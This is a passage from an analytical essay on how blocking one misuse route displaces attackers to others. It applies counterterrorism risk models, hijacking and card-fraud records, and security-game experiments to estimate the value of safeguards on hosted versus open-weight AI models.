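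Their main example shows how this can lead to a bad decision. It returns to the attacker with two plans. Both sides initially estimate that the weaker plan has a 0.3 chance of success and the stronger 0.6. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can concentrate on one plan, reducing the deaths from it to 100,000, or split the effort, reducing the deaths from either plan to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed.

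An analyst who reasons from the shared estimates predicts that the attacker will use the stronger plan, and defends against that. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether the stronger plan would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker uses it. With probability 0.4 it wouldn't, so the attacker turns to the weaker plan, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Concentrating on the stronger plan saves

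0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives,

while splitting the effort saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Research matters only if it can change which plan the attacker chooses. If the attacker could learn only that the stronger plan's chance of success was 0.4 or 0.8, and the weaker plan's 0.25 or 0.35, the stronger plan would remain the better choice in every case. Concentrating on it would then be correct, as the simple analysis suggests.

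The attacker in this example never reacts to the defences, because the attacker cares only about success and the defences reduce deaths without changing the chances of success. The mistake therefore comes from leaving out the attacker's research, and an event tree with an extra stage for it would give the right answer. Switching plans would make matters worse. If the defender concentrated on the stronger plan, an attacker who could see the defences and wanted to kill as many people as possible would use the weaker one. Even if the attacker could do no research, the expected deaths would be 300,000, compared with 120,000 if the defender had split the effort.

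Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that "toy examples" do not show that other methods would work on a realistic scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot condition on knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample can disprove a general claim. They are right about counterexamples, but a counterexample can't show how often the error occurs or how large it usually is.

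Their point about knowledge needs qualifying. An analyst who doesn't know whether the stronger plan would work can still correctly predict that an attacker who can find out will choose it with probability 0.6. The analyst goes wrong only by not knowing what the attacker can research or that some relevant fact exists. The records of elite and ordinary attackers illustrate the second case, since an analyst without the breakdown by skill would read them correctly and still pick the wrong type of attack as the harder one.

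Ezell also cited a crisis forecasting system built for the US military's research agency, with targets of 80 per cent accuracy and 70 per cent precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation by Sean O'Brien, who found that simple models could come close to those targets mainly by repeating the previous period's values. Such models miss the start and end of every conflict. A forecast that misusers will choose the same routes as the year before could also score well for years, then fail when a developer blocked a route.

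### Planning for a set of probabilities

Brown and Cox propose robust optimisation as a remedy. The analyst lists all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, called the uncertainty set, and the defender chooses the defence whose worst result over that set is the least bad. In the example, the set has three members, one for each thing the attacker might be able to research. Brown and Cox assume that an attacker who can check both attack plans prefers the weaker one when both would work. This attacker uses the weaker plan with probability 0.3, uses the stronger with probability 0.42, and otherwise does not attack. The table gives the expected deaths.

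| What the attacker can find out | Defend against the weaker plan | Defend against the stronger plan | Split the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether the stronger plan would work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| Worst case | 612,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the effort is the robust choice, but it leads to 60,000 more deaths than concentrating on the stronger plan if the attacker can find out nothing useful. A defender with good reason to believe the attacker is uninformed should therefore not split the effort. If the only other possibility is an attacker who can check the stronger plan, concentrating on that plan is better whenever the probability of an uninformed attacker is above 0.375. If the only other possibility is an attacker who can check both plans, that probability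 has to be above 0.77.

The size of the set determines how cautious the plan is. If the set has only one member, robust optimisation reduces to ordinary expected value, and if it allows every possible choice by the attacker, the result is the minimax plan. Most useful sets lie in between. In the three-route example with a budget of 0.15, suppose that route C keeps its 10 per cent of misusers and route B's share could be anything from 20 per cent up to some limit b. The fixed-share plan then has a worst-case risk of 0.145 + 0.05b, and the minimax plan has a risk of 0.1675 whatever route B's share is. The two are equal when b is 45 per cent, so a developer choosing between the plans only needs to know whether more than 45 per cent of misusers could end up on route B.

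Brown and Cox add that robust problems are often easier to compute than the expected-value versions. But someone must still decide what belongs in the set, and a defender who doesn't know that the attacker can do research will leave out the last two rows of the table. The method replaces a precise guess with a vaguer one, which is better if the vaguer guess is more likely to include the truth.

### Several methods on one problem

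In most of these examples, the critic designed the problem to make event trees fail. In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism Risk Management*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) applied event trees, influence diagrams, Bayesian networks, decision trees, game theory and combinations of these to the same illustrative examples of screening shipping containers for radiological material. They compared each method's assumptions, the probabilities it requires, the level of risk it gives and what a risk manager could learn from it.

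Merrick and Parnell found that estimating how likely each of the attacker's decisions is, as experts must do for an event tree, is a complex judgement, especially when the attacker adapts to the defences. Methods that model the attacker's decision break this judgement into smaller ones. They also show explicitly how the attacker adapts to a defence and how the risk shifts as a result. Ezell and von Winterfeldt had defended event trees on the ground that they divide a hard judgement into easier ones. Merrick and Parnell's finding makes this an argument for modelling the attacker's decision instead, because event trees do not divide the hardest judgement, which is what the attacker will decide.

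The comparison can't show which method best predicts what smugglers do, because it included no observations of smugglers. Parnell was also hardly neutral, since he had chaired the committee. He had made a related argument with Smith and Moxley in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (2009), which presents a defender-attacker-defender model for bioterrorism and warns that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can produce a different ranking of risks.

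In the three-route example, blocking route A ranks above halving the shared step in an event tree that uses the present shares. The order reverses in a decision tree where the misuser takes the best route. Both trees use the same chances of success, so the reversal comes entirely from how they model the misuser's choice of route.

### Probabilities on the attacker's reasoning

The experts' probabilities for the attacker's decision do not respond to new defences, and the committee's model assumes an attacker who knows too much. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) proposes a method that tries to avoid both faults by combining statistical risk analysis with game theory. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios and Rios Insua) applies the method to defending targets against terrorists.

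The defender assumes that the attacker will make the choice that seems best, but admits to not knowing the attacker's aims and beliefs. Let Ψ(a, d) be the value that the attacker places on attack a when the defences are d. The defender treats Ψ as random, and calculates

p(a | d) = the probability that a has the highest Ψ(a, d) of all the attacks.

A computer can simulate many possible attackers, each with particular aims and beliefs, and find the best attack for each one. The share who choose attack a when the defences are d gives an estimate of p(a | d). The defender then chooses the d that minimises the expected loss, Σ p(a | d) · L(a, d), where L is the loss to the defender. The model produces the attack probabilities, as the committee wanted, and they change with d. It also allows attackers to be misinformed, as DHS insisted real terrorists would be.

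The method can also give the displaced share d in the three-route example. Suppose everyone on route A knows it has a 0.30 chance of success, but their guesses about route B's chance are spread evenly between 0 and 0.30. When route A closes, they move to route B if they think its chance is at least 0.15, and otherwise give up. Half of them move, so d is 0.5 and blocking route A is worth 0.21 − 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.14.

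If public warnings about unreliable open-weight models lower every misuser's guess about route B by 0.05, without changing what the models can do, only a third of the misusers move to route B, and blocking route A is worth 0.163. The warnings have value only because misusers act on what they believe, so a fixed-probability tree would give them none. Brown and Cox make a similar point when they recommend making attacks look less attractive as well as less likely to succeed.

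Adversarial risk analysis would handle Brown and Cox's uncertainty set by giving each row of the table a probability. If the rows are equally likely, expected deaths would be 194,000 when the defender concentrates on the stronger plan and 136,000 when the defender splits the effort, so the method agrees with robust optimisation. If the defender is 80 per cent sure that the attacker can find out nothing useful, and divides the remaining 20 per cent equally among the other rows, the figures are about 100,000 and 125,000, and the method recommends concentrating instead. Robust optimisation would ignore the 80 per cent estimate, which is sensible if the estimate is a guess but wasteful if good intelligence supports it.

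The attacker may also be trying to predict the defender, who must then think about what the attacker thinks the defender will do, and so on. This chain of guesses is shorter when the attacker can see the defences before acting, as a misuser often can by sending a request to a hosted model. Some later work drops the assumption that attackers choose whatever seems best to them. *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016) assumes that defenders maximise their expected utility but not that attackers do.

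The department's objection about missing data also applies to adversarial risk analysis, since the defender needs a probability distribution over what attackers want and believe. The data may be easier to collect than the department feared, because the questions are narrower. It is easier to find out whether misusers know that open-weight models exist, or how many failures they tolerate before giving up, than to predict what share of them will take each route after a change that nobody has made yet. But if the analyst only imagines the answers, the distribution is as much a guess as the department's original probabilities, and the extra calculation makes that harder to see.

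## Field records of offenders who switched

The displaced share of one half in the last example came from an assumption about what misusers believe. Economists and criminologists have measured a similar quantity among real offenders who lost an option. They divide the extra offences elsewhere by the offences that a new defence prevented. This ratio, as in the police guides' example of 100 crimes prevented and 50 displaced, understates d if the people who move do less damage by the new method.

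### Hijackers after the metal detectors

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports in other countries soon followed. Before that date, there were more than 16 skyjackings a quarter worldwide, according to *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003). Sandler and his colleagues estimated in 1990 that the detectors brought an immediate and lasting drop of almost 11 a quarter.

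Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked at what happened to other kinds of attack, using quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, sorted by type. Their model predicts the count of each type from earlier counts of all the types, and tests whether the level shifted when governments introduced each of six policies. After airports introduced metal detectors, skyjackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, while kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, rose. Sandler gives the sizes as 14 fewer skyjackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents not involving aircraft, and 7 more assassinations.

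Twelve more hostage incidents for 14 fewer skyjackings is a ratio of 0.86. Adding the assassinations raises it to 1.36. A displaced share cannot exceed 1, but this ratio can because it counts attacks, not attackers, and a group that gives up one hijacking may be able to carry out two kidnappings instead. The ratio is probably a little high, since the 14 leaves out the fall in incidents involving diplomats.

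Whether the detectors did more harm than good in this period depends on how bad each kind of attack is. If a hostage incident on the ground is as bad as a skyjacking, the estimates imply that total harm rose unless an assassination is less than two-sevenths as bad as either. Sandler is more definite about American embassies, which the government fortified in October 1976. Attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but terrorists killed more diplomats and soldiers outside the secured compounds. He considers those attacks worse for society than the ones the fortification prevented. He prefers policies that reduce terrorists' resources, because they should reduce every kind of attack. The same reasoning supports hardening the step that all the routes share in the three-route example.

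The estimates for metal detectors rest on only 20 quarters of data from before 1973, and terrorism was growing quickly in those years. State Department counts, reprinted by Sandler, rose from 125 transnational incidents in 1968 to 558 in 1972. The average was 290 a year in the five years before the detectors and 399 in the five years after. Enders and Sandler's estimates imply a net increase of about five attacks a quarter, or 20 a year, which is a small part of that rise. The result therefore depends on how well their model separates the effect of the detectors from other changes at the time. They also had no comparison group, because airports worldwide installed the machines at about the same time.

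Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) pooled five studies of airport security in a systematic review. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention measures, they found an average of 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The effect on all attacks together was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they largely covered the same attacks, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. CrimeSolutions nevertheless rates airport screening "Promising" based only on the fall in hijackings, though its page mentions the other attacks. Public Safety Canada's summary of the review reports an almost complete lack of high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure.

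Some later work has found less switching. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, followed only the terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. This design is closer to what d describes, since it concerns the people who lost their route. They found displacement to some kinds of attack, target and weapon and reductions in others. *Unstoppable?*, an earlier thesis by Hsu (2011), examined three counter-terrorism measures and found no displacement in most cases. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether the security measures that followed the attacks of September 2001 pushed terrorists towards American targets abroad, and the data did not support the idea.

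This disagreement partly follows academic disciplines. Enders, an economist, explains in the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* that terrorist groups economise much as businesses do, so when one kind of attack takes more resources, they should switch to similar ones. Hsu's tradition in criminology expects offenders to give up fairly often. Each side has tended to find what its theory predicts, though they also used different databases and tests.

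None of these studies could detect every kind of switch. Enders and Sandler counted transnational attacks, so a group that turned from hijacking to bombing police stations in its own country would seem to have given up attacks. The Global Terrorism Database, which Hsu and his colleagues used, leaves out plots that the authorities stopped before an attack began. Many hijackers were also not terrorists. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) analysed terrorist and non-terrorist hijackings using Federal Aviation Administration records, and found that metal detectors and police at checkpoints reduced the rate of new attempts. But data on terrorist attacks alone would not show what the non-terrorist hijackers did next.

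### Card fraud after chip and PIN

British banks replaced the signature on card payments with a four-digit number and the magnetic strip with a chip that is harder to copy. According to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud, says APACS* (2006), the scheme began on 1 January 2005 and became compulsory in equipped shops on 14 February 2006. It made fraud harder with copied cards, lost or stolen cards, and new cards stolen from the post. It did not protect purchases made by internet, phone or mail order, which the industry calls "card-not-present".

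The industry published its losses by type every year, so this record is better than most. In the following table, the 2004 figures are from the payments association APACS, as The Register (2005) reported them, and the rest are from a UK Cards Association release reprinted in PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* (2011). The 2004 figure for cards stolen from the post is the total minus the other types. All amounts are in millions of pounds.

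| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-not-present | 150.8 | 212.7 | 290.5 | 328.4 | 266.4 | 226.9 |
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 98.6 | 144.3 | 169.8 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 68.5 | 56.2 | 54.1 | 47.7 | 44.4 |
| Stolen from the post | 72 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Identity theft | 36.9 | 31.9 | 34.1 | 47.4 | 38.2 | 38.1 |
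| Total | 504 | 427.0 | 535.2 | 609.9 | 440.0 | 365.4 |

In 2004, the three kinds of fraud that chip and PIN addressed made up 63 per cent of losses, and card-not-present fraud made up 30 per cent. These shares are Fussell-Vesely values, and a bank that ranked its problems by them would have put chip and PIN well ahead of online security. That would have been right for shops, since losses at British retailers fell by 67 per cent between 2004 and 2009, according to Electronic Payments International's *A concerted effort to lower payments fraud in the UK*. But total losses were 21 per cent higher in 2008 than in 2004, and card-not-present fraud made up 54 per cent of the 2008 total.

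Some fraudsters kept the same method and changed country. Counterfeit fraud fell at first and then rose to a peak in 2008. Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%* reports APACS's explanation that criminals were stealing card details in Britain and using copied cards in countries without chip and PIN. Losses abroad rose by 77 per cent in 2007, to £207.6 million. An evaluation of chip and PIN that covered only fraud within Britain, or only the first two years, would have missed much of this increase.

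Dividing the rise in card-not-present fraud by the fall in the three protected types gives an estimate of the displaced share, but the rise includes fraud that would have come with growing online sales even if no thief had changed method. Card-not-present fraud was already growing before the scheme began. IT Pro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent* gives a rise of 243 per cent between 2001 and 2008, which implies about £96 million in 2001 and average growth of about 16 per cent a year up to 2004. The last column of the next table counts only the rise beyond that trend.

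| Period | Rise in card-not-present fraud (£m) | Fall in the protected types (£m) | Ratio | Ratio after removing the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2006 | 62 | 134 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 2004 to 2008 | 178 | 82 | 2.2 | 0.63 |
| 2004 to 2010 | 76 | 216 | 0.35 | below zero |

The ratio for 2008 is high partly because copied cards used abroad, though a case of displacement, count as a protected type and so make the fall in protected types look smaller. The ratio for 2010 is low because the routes fraudsters had moved to were closing too. By then shops and cardholders had signed up to password checks for online purchases, banks were using better detection software, and more countries had adopted chip and PIN. Total losses in 2010 were the lowest since 2000. This roughly fits Böhme and Moore's iterated weakest link model, in which a defence does little until the defender has also dealt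 with the next threats in line.

APACS itself gave both explanations for the rise in card-not-present fraud, the popularity of online shopping and criminals looking for an alternative. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reports that card-not-present losses rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005, while total card losses fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million. Losses from all other types of card fraud therefore fell by £53.6 million, and the rise in card-not-present losses was 0.38 times that fall. Very little of the rise was online, despite the first article's title. According to Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud is changing direction*, internet fraud rose by only 5 per cent, from £55 million to £58 million, but fraud by phone and mail order more than doubled, from £15 million to almost £33 million. Growth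 in online shopping can't explain the increase in phone and mail-order fraud. Thieves with stolen card numbers who could no longer use them in shops might well have turned to the phone, though a change in how banks classified fraud would also produce such a jump.

It is hard to separate offenders' response from an existing trend using a single year. Card-not-present fraud grew by 6 per cent in 2003 and by 24 per cent in 2004, according to Pinsent Masons. The ratio for early 2005 would be 0.30 if the 2003 growth rate had continued, and 0.07 if the 2004 rate had.

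Losses also need comparing with spending. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009) reports that fraud took 0.12 per cent of card turnover in 2008, down from 0.14 per cent in 2004. At the 2004 rate, the 2008 losses would have been about £710 million instead of £610 million, so chip and PIN may have helped even in the worst year. Card-not-present fraud, which it did not prevent, still remained attractive to offenders. Jones (2012) quotes industry figures for 2010 of £54 billion for online card spending and £428 billion for all card purchases. Card-not-present losses were about 0.42 per cent of online spending, while total card losses were about 0.09 per cent of all purchases. The first rate is a slight overestimate because card-not-present losses include phone and mail order.

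The industry counted only what banks and merchants lost, so its figures omit fraud that customers paid for themselves. Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* points out that password checks for online shopping came with terms that made customers liable, which could explain part of the fall after 2008. It also notes that firms received 483,666 complaints about disputed charges in the first half of 2012. Fraudsters may also have moved from cards to other kinds of fraud. The National Fraud Authority put the cost of all fraud in Britain at more than £38 billion a year, of which card and bank fraud was just over 1 per cent. If criminals had made up the whole fall of about £139 million between 2004 and 2010 through other fraud, the national total would have risen by less than 0.5 per cent, too little to notice.

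### Burglary, theft and the areas next door

Criminologists have a much larger set of cases, mostly of ordinary crime in particular places. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make crime harder, riskier or less rewarding at the place where it happens, for example with better locks or lighting. Only 102 of the evaluations examined displacement or its opposite, diffusion of benefits, and these contained 574 observations. The reviewers found displacement in 26 per cent of the observations and diffusion in 27 per cent.

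According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers independently read each observation and recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The 26 per cent is therefore a share of observations, and a case in which one burglar in ten moved counts the same as a case in which all of them did. The Center's *Appendix A* advises readers to treat the results as a general guide. The figure can still suggest a rough upper limit, since d would average 0.26 if crime moved in full wherever the reviewers saw displacement and nowhere else. The finding that displaced crime is usually smaller than the gains would put the average lower, but it rests on the 13 studies in which the reviewers could weigh displaced crime against the gains.

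To measure a spillover, an evaluator needs crime counts from the treated area, a ring of streets around it, and a similar area too far away to be affected. Suppose, as an invented example, that crimes fall from 400 to 300 in the treated area and rise from 400 to 420 in the ring. Dividing the rise in the ring by the fall in the treated area gives 20/100, or 0.2. But if crime in the distant area fell by 10 per cent over the same period, we would expect 360 crimes in both the treated area and the ring without the measure. The measure then prevented 60 crimes in the treated area and added 60 in the ring, so the ratio is 1. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on the comparison area, as the card-fraud estimates depend on the earlier trend.

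Many older studies lacked such counts. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, note that earlier reviews were descriptive and that reviewers often had to accept an evaluator's own statement about whether displacement had occurred. Reliable statistical methods for estimating its extent were then fairly new. Their review combines numerical results from police operations in small areas to examine whether crime rose or fell nearby. Guerette and Bowers both co-wrote it, so it is a more rigorous continuation of the 2009 work, not an independent check.

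*Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area based interventions* reports that a national evaluation of the New Deal for Communities, an English programme for deprived neighbourhoods, found virtually no displacement of crime around the programme's areas and fairly widespread benefits in neighbouring ones. Criminologists usually explain such diffusion of benefits by offenders' uncertainty. Burglars who hear that the police are active in one district do not know exactly where it ends, so they avoid the streets around it as well.

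Evaluators in these studies mostly check nearby streets, so they would miss a burglar who drives to another town or gives up burglary for benefit fraud. Even a large spillover can go undetected if it is spread thinly, because 100 displaced crimes among 5,000 in a wide area would raise the count by 2 per cent, which is within normal variation. When these studies report no displacement, it often means only that evaluators found none where they looked. In about half of the evaluations that Guerette and Bowers collected, nobody had looked for it at all. On the other hand, if most offenders did move elsewhere, we would expect some of them to turn up in the nearest streets.

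### From these offenders to misusers of AI

The measured ratios can go into the formula for the value of blocking route A, 0.21 − 0.14d, if we assume that misusers of AI would react like the offenders in each record. There is no evidence here for that assumption. If a ratio equals the share of people who moved, it can replace d directly. But if the records already reflect the lower success of people who moved, as money lost to fraud may do, the ratio r is the share of the blocking benefit that was lost, and blocking A is worth 0.21 × (1 − r).

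| Record | Ratio | Value of blocking A if the ratio is d | Value if the ratio is the benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, 2004 to 2006, trend removed | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Situational crime prevention, upper figure | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Card fraud, 2004 to 2006 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Metal detectors, hostage incidents only | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Metal detectors, pooled studies | 1.09 | 0.07 (with d = 1) | −0.02 |

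Halving the step that all three routes share was worth 0.13. Blocking route A is worth more than that using the figures for ordinary crime, and less using the figures for hijacking. For card fraud, which safeguard ranks higher depends on how the trend is treated and which of the last two columns applies. A developer relying on these records could therefore justify putting either safeguard first by choosing which kind of offender to use.

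Switching from a hosted model to an open-weight one takes a download and perhaps some hardware. This seems closer to the position of a card thief who moves from shops to phone orders, and needs little more than the card numbers he already has, than to that of a burglar who has to travel and learn new streets. The ratios from neighbourhood crime may therefore be too low for AI misuse. However, most people who ask a model for something harmful may be less committed than a hijacker, which would make them less likely to switch.

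Both considerations concern the average misuser. The three-route example treats every success as equally harmful, but in a real population the people most likely to cause very serious harm may also be the least likely to give up. If one misuser in twenty is that determined and all of them switch, while only a quarter of the others do, the displaced share is 0.29 for the whole population but 1 for the group that matters most. For that group, only a third of the value calculated from the fixed-probability tree remains.

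## Experiments with people who choose targets

Field records show how much crime moved, but not what the offenders knew or how they compared their options. In an experiment, the researcher sets the options, changes the defences and watches whether the choices change. The computer scientist Milind Tambe and his colleagues at the University of Southern California ran many such experiments because security agencies were already using their software to place guards. Los Angeles International Airport adopted one of their programs in August 2007, and the Federal Air Marshals Service followed in October 2009. The software was based on the assumption that an attacker would study the defences and then pick the best target without error.

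### Eight doors and a few guards

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested that assumption on engineering students. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it. Each student chose one of eight doors, hoping to find it unguarded. Each door had its own reward if it was unguarded and penalty if it was guarded. The researchers compared six ways of placing the guards under four sets of rewards and penalties. Some students knew nothing about the defence, some had seen 5 or 20 past placements, and some had unlimited observations. Students started with $8, gained or lost 15 cents a point, and took home $13.09 on average.

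Under the first set of payoffs, the defence designed for a perfect player should have earned the defender 0.39 points a game. Against students with unlimited observations, it lost 2.19 points. Only 12.5 per cent of them chose the predicted door, the same rate as random choice among eight doors. This figure makes the students look more careless than they were, because the prediction also required them to break ties between equally good doors in the defender's favour. A rival defence lost only 0.33 points. Its designers allowed for students choosing any door within 2.5 points of the best and believing that the guards were spread more evenly than they were.

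Under the third set of payoffs, with unlimited observations, the perfect-player defence did significantly better than all the others, although Pita and colleagues later found settings for their own method that beat it. In the fourth set, every point the student won was a point the defender lost. In games like this, including the three-route example, the perfect-player and minimax defences are identical, and a misuser's bad choice cannot hurt the defender. In the first set, a bad choice could hurt both sides. The perfect-player defence left the defender expecting to lose 5 points at one door, and some students opened doors that a perfect player would have avoided.

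### Quantal response

Tambe's group then needed a model of imperfect players. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, used one called quantal response, in which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability that a player attacks target i is

qᵢ = e^(λUᵢ) / Σₖ e^(λUₖ),

where Uᵢ is the expected payoff from target i and λ measures how reliably the player picks the better option. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random. As λ grows without limit, the choice becomes the best response of a fully rational misuser.

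The experiment took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Players opened one of eight gates, knowing that guards stood behind three of them and how likely each gate was to have one. One gate had a guard with probability 0.59, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, so its expected payoff was

0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3 = 1.51 points.

Yang and colleagues tried ten defences on each of seven sets of payoffs, with at least 80 players for every combination. Each player played 40 games and did not learn the results until the end.

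The best-fitting λ was 0.55 for a first group of online players and 0.76 for the data from Pita's earlier work. At 0.76, players choose a gate worth one point more than another about 2.1 times as often, and at 0.55 about 1.7 times as often. Defences designed against quantal response did significantly better than the perfect-player defence under six of the seven sets of payoffs, and beat the defence designed for the worst possible choice under all seven. This second result is a reason for caution about minimax when the two sides want different things, because a minimax defence places guards against attacks that few players would choose.

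### Two models that agree until someone blocks a route

We can apply quantal response to the three routes by using each route's chance of success as its payoff and setting λ = 10. The three exponentials are e³ = 20.1, e² = 7.4 and e¹ = 2.7, which sum to 30.2. Dividing each by this total gives the share of misusers who choose each route. When the developer blocks route A, that route's payoff drops to zero and the shares change.

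| Route | Chance of success today | Share today | Share after blocking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hosted model | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| B, open-weight model | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| C, no AI | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Risk | | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Under quantal response, today's shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, almost the same as the fixed-probability tree's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the risk is the same to two decimal places. But blocking A lowers the risk by 39 per cent under quantal response and by 81 per cent under the fixed tree. More records of misusers under the present defences couldn't show which model is right, because the tree could adopt the quantal-response shares. The models make different predictions only when a defence changes.

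A λ of 10 is closer to the experimental values than it seems, because the units differ. At the gate described above, success is worth 11 points more than failure, so 0.76 per point corresponds to about 8.4 per unit of success probability. Gates with larger or smaller stakes would give other figures. The exact number matters little here, since blocking A lowers the risk by 0.10 at every value of λ. Quantal response depends only on the differences between payoffs, and these stay the same when blocking A changes the available chances from 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.20, 0.10 and 0. If the chances were unevenly spaced, λ would matter. For example, if route B succeeded with probability 0.25, blocking A would lower the risk by 0.10 against misusers who chose at random, 0.058 at λ = 10 and 0.05 against a best response.

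The model also has 9 per cent of misusers still trying the blocked route. That may be too many, because a misuser whose every request fails will presumably notice. If everyone drops route A, the remaining misusers divide between B and C in the ratio 73 to 27, and the risk is 0.17, a fall of 33 per cent.

Quantal response also changes the order of the safeguards. Halving the chance of success at the step all three routes share lowers the risk by 0.14, to 0.12, which is a larger reduction than blocking A gives. The risk falls by slightly more than half because the routes' chances of success are now closer together, so error-prone misusers pick the best route less often. With a budget of 0.15, the levelled minimax plan gives a risk of 0.161 and the fixed-share plan 0.166. Levelling is still better, but by much less than against misusers who never make mistakes.

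### How well the model fits

Quantal response predicts the players better than perfect rationality does, but it does not predict them well. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, checked it against choices under 100 other sets of payoffs. The predicted pattern passed a standard test of fit in only 8 of them. They then replaced the expected payoff with a cruder sum,

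−9.85x + 0.37R + 0.15P,

where x is the probability of a guard, R the reward and P the penalty, written as a negative number. This version fitted 51 per cent of the cases. A likely reason is that people use rules of thumb and don't multiply probabilities by payoffs. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (2015) compared ten models and also found that versions with fitted weights clearly outperformed plain quantal response.

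A tree with fixed probabilities in effect gives x, the chance that a gate is guarded, a weight of zero. These players' weight on x was far from zero. Making a guard ten percentage points more likely cuts a gate's attraction, relative to any other gate, to 37 per cent of what it was, and offsetting that takes about 2.7 more points of reward.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested 27 current and former members of an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps, who might resemble real attackers more closely. The experts' λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for online workers, so they were somewhat better at finding the best gate but still far from perfect. The defence based on the cruder sum did better against them than the perfect-player defence for all 22 sets of payoffs, and the difference was statistically significant for 19 of them.

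The case for modelling the attacker is weaker when the alternative is a cautious defence. One such method, MATCH, limits what the defender can lose from a player's mistake to a multiple of what the player loses by making it, without trying to predict the mistake. MATCH had beaten defences based on plain quantal response. Against online workers, the defence based on the cruder sum did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 cases and significantly worse in one. Against the experts, it did better in 6 cases and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 13.

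The weights fitted to one game also worked less well in another. With 24 gates and 9 guards, the defence using the old weights beat MATCH in 8 cases and lost in 3. After the researchers fitted new weights to the larger game, with −15.29 in place of −9.85, the defence won 11 and lost 1. An analyst would have little reason to expect a weight from either game to be right for misusers of AI.

A model can also fit people's choices closely without producing a good defence. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) reused Nguyen's data to compare two ways of training a model of the attacker. The first trains the model to predict attacks, then designs a defence around the predictions. The second trains it directly on how well the resulting defence performs. The second method gave the defender better results, except in the eight-target version when there were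 fewer than ten training games. Its largest advantage in that version was 33 per cent.

### Players who came back

All of these players chose once against each defence, whereas a misuser can try, fail and try something else, and a developer can respond in turn. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) studied this kind of repeated play in *A Game of Thrones*. Online players acted as poachers in a park of 25 cells with 96 animals and 9 rangers, each of whom protected one cell. A coloured map showed how likely each cell was to have a ranger. After each of five rounds, the researchers fitted a model to the choices so far, calculated new patrols and invited the same players back. Each experiment took 2.3 weeks on average, and about 38 people finished all five rounds, earning $7.60 on average.

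Players attacked a similar cell in the next round 75 per cent of the time after a success and 52 per cent of the time after a failure. A similar cell was one close to the old one in ranger probability, animals, penalty and distance from the start. The share of players who changed to a different kind of target was thus roughly twice as high after a failure, at 48 per cent against 25. Failing may not explain the whole difference, since players who failed had probably chosen better-guarded cells to begin with. Players who failed still switched more slowly than a best response would imply, but much faster than fixed shares allow.

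The experiment also shows what can go wrong when a defender uses data from one period to set defences for the next. Kar and colleagues first fitted Nguyen's weights to the opening round, when players had faced only one pattern of patrols. The weight on rangers came out positive, as if poachers were drawn to them. A defender who believed this would use a fixed patrol and leave several cells open in every round. The researchers traced the error to the way people perceive probabilities, and corrected for it with a curve that overweights high chances of meeting a ranger and underweights low and moderate ones.

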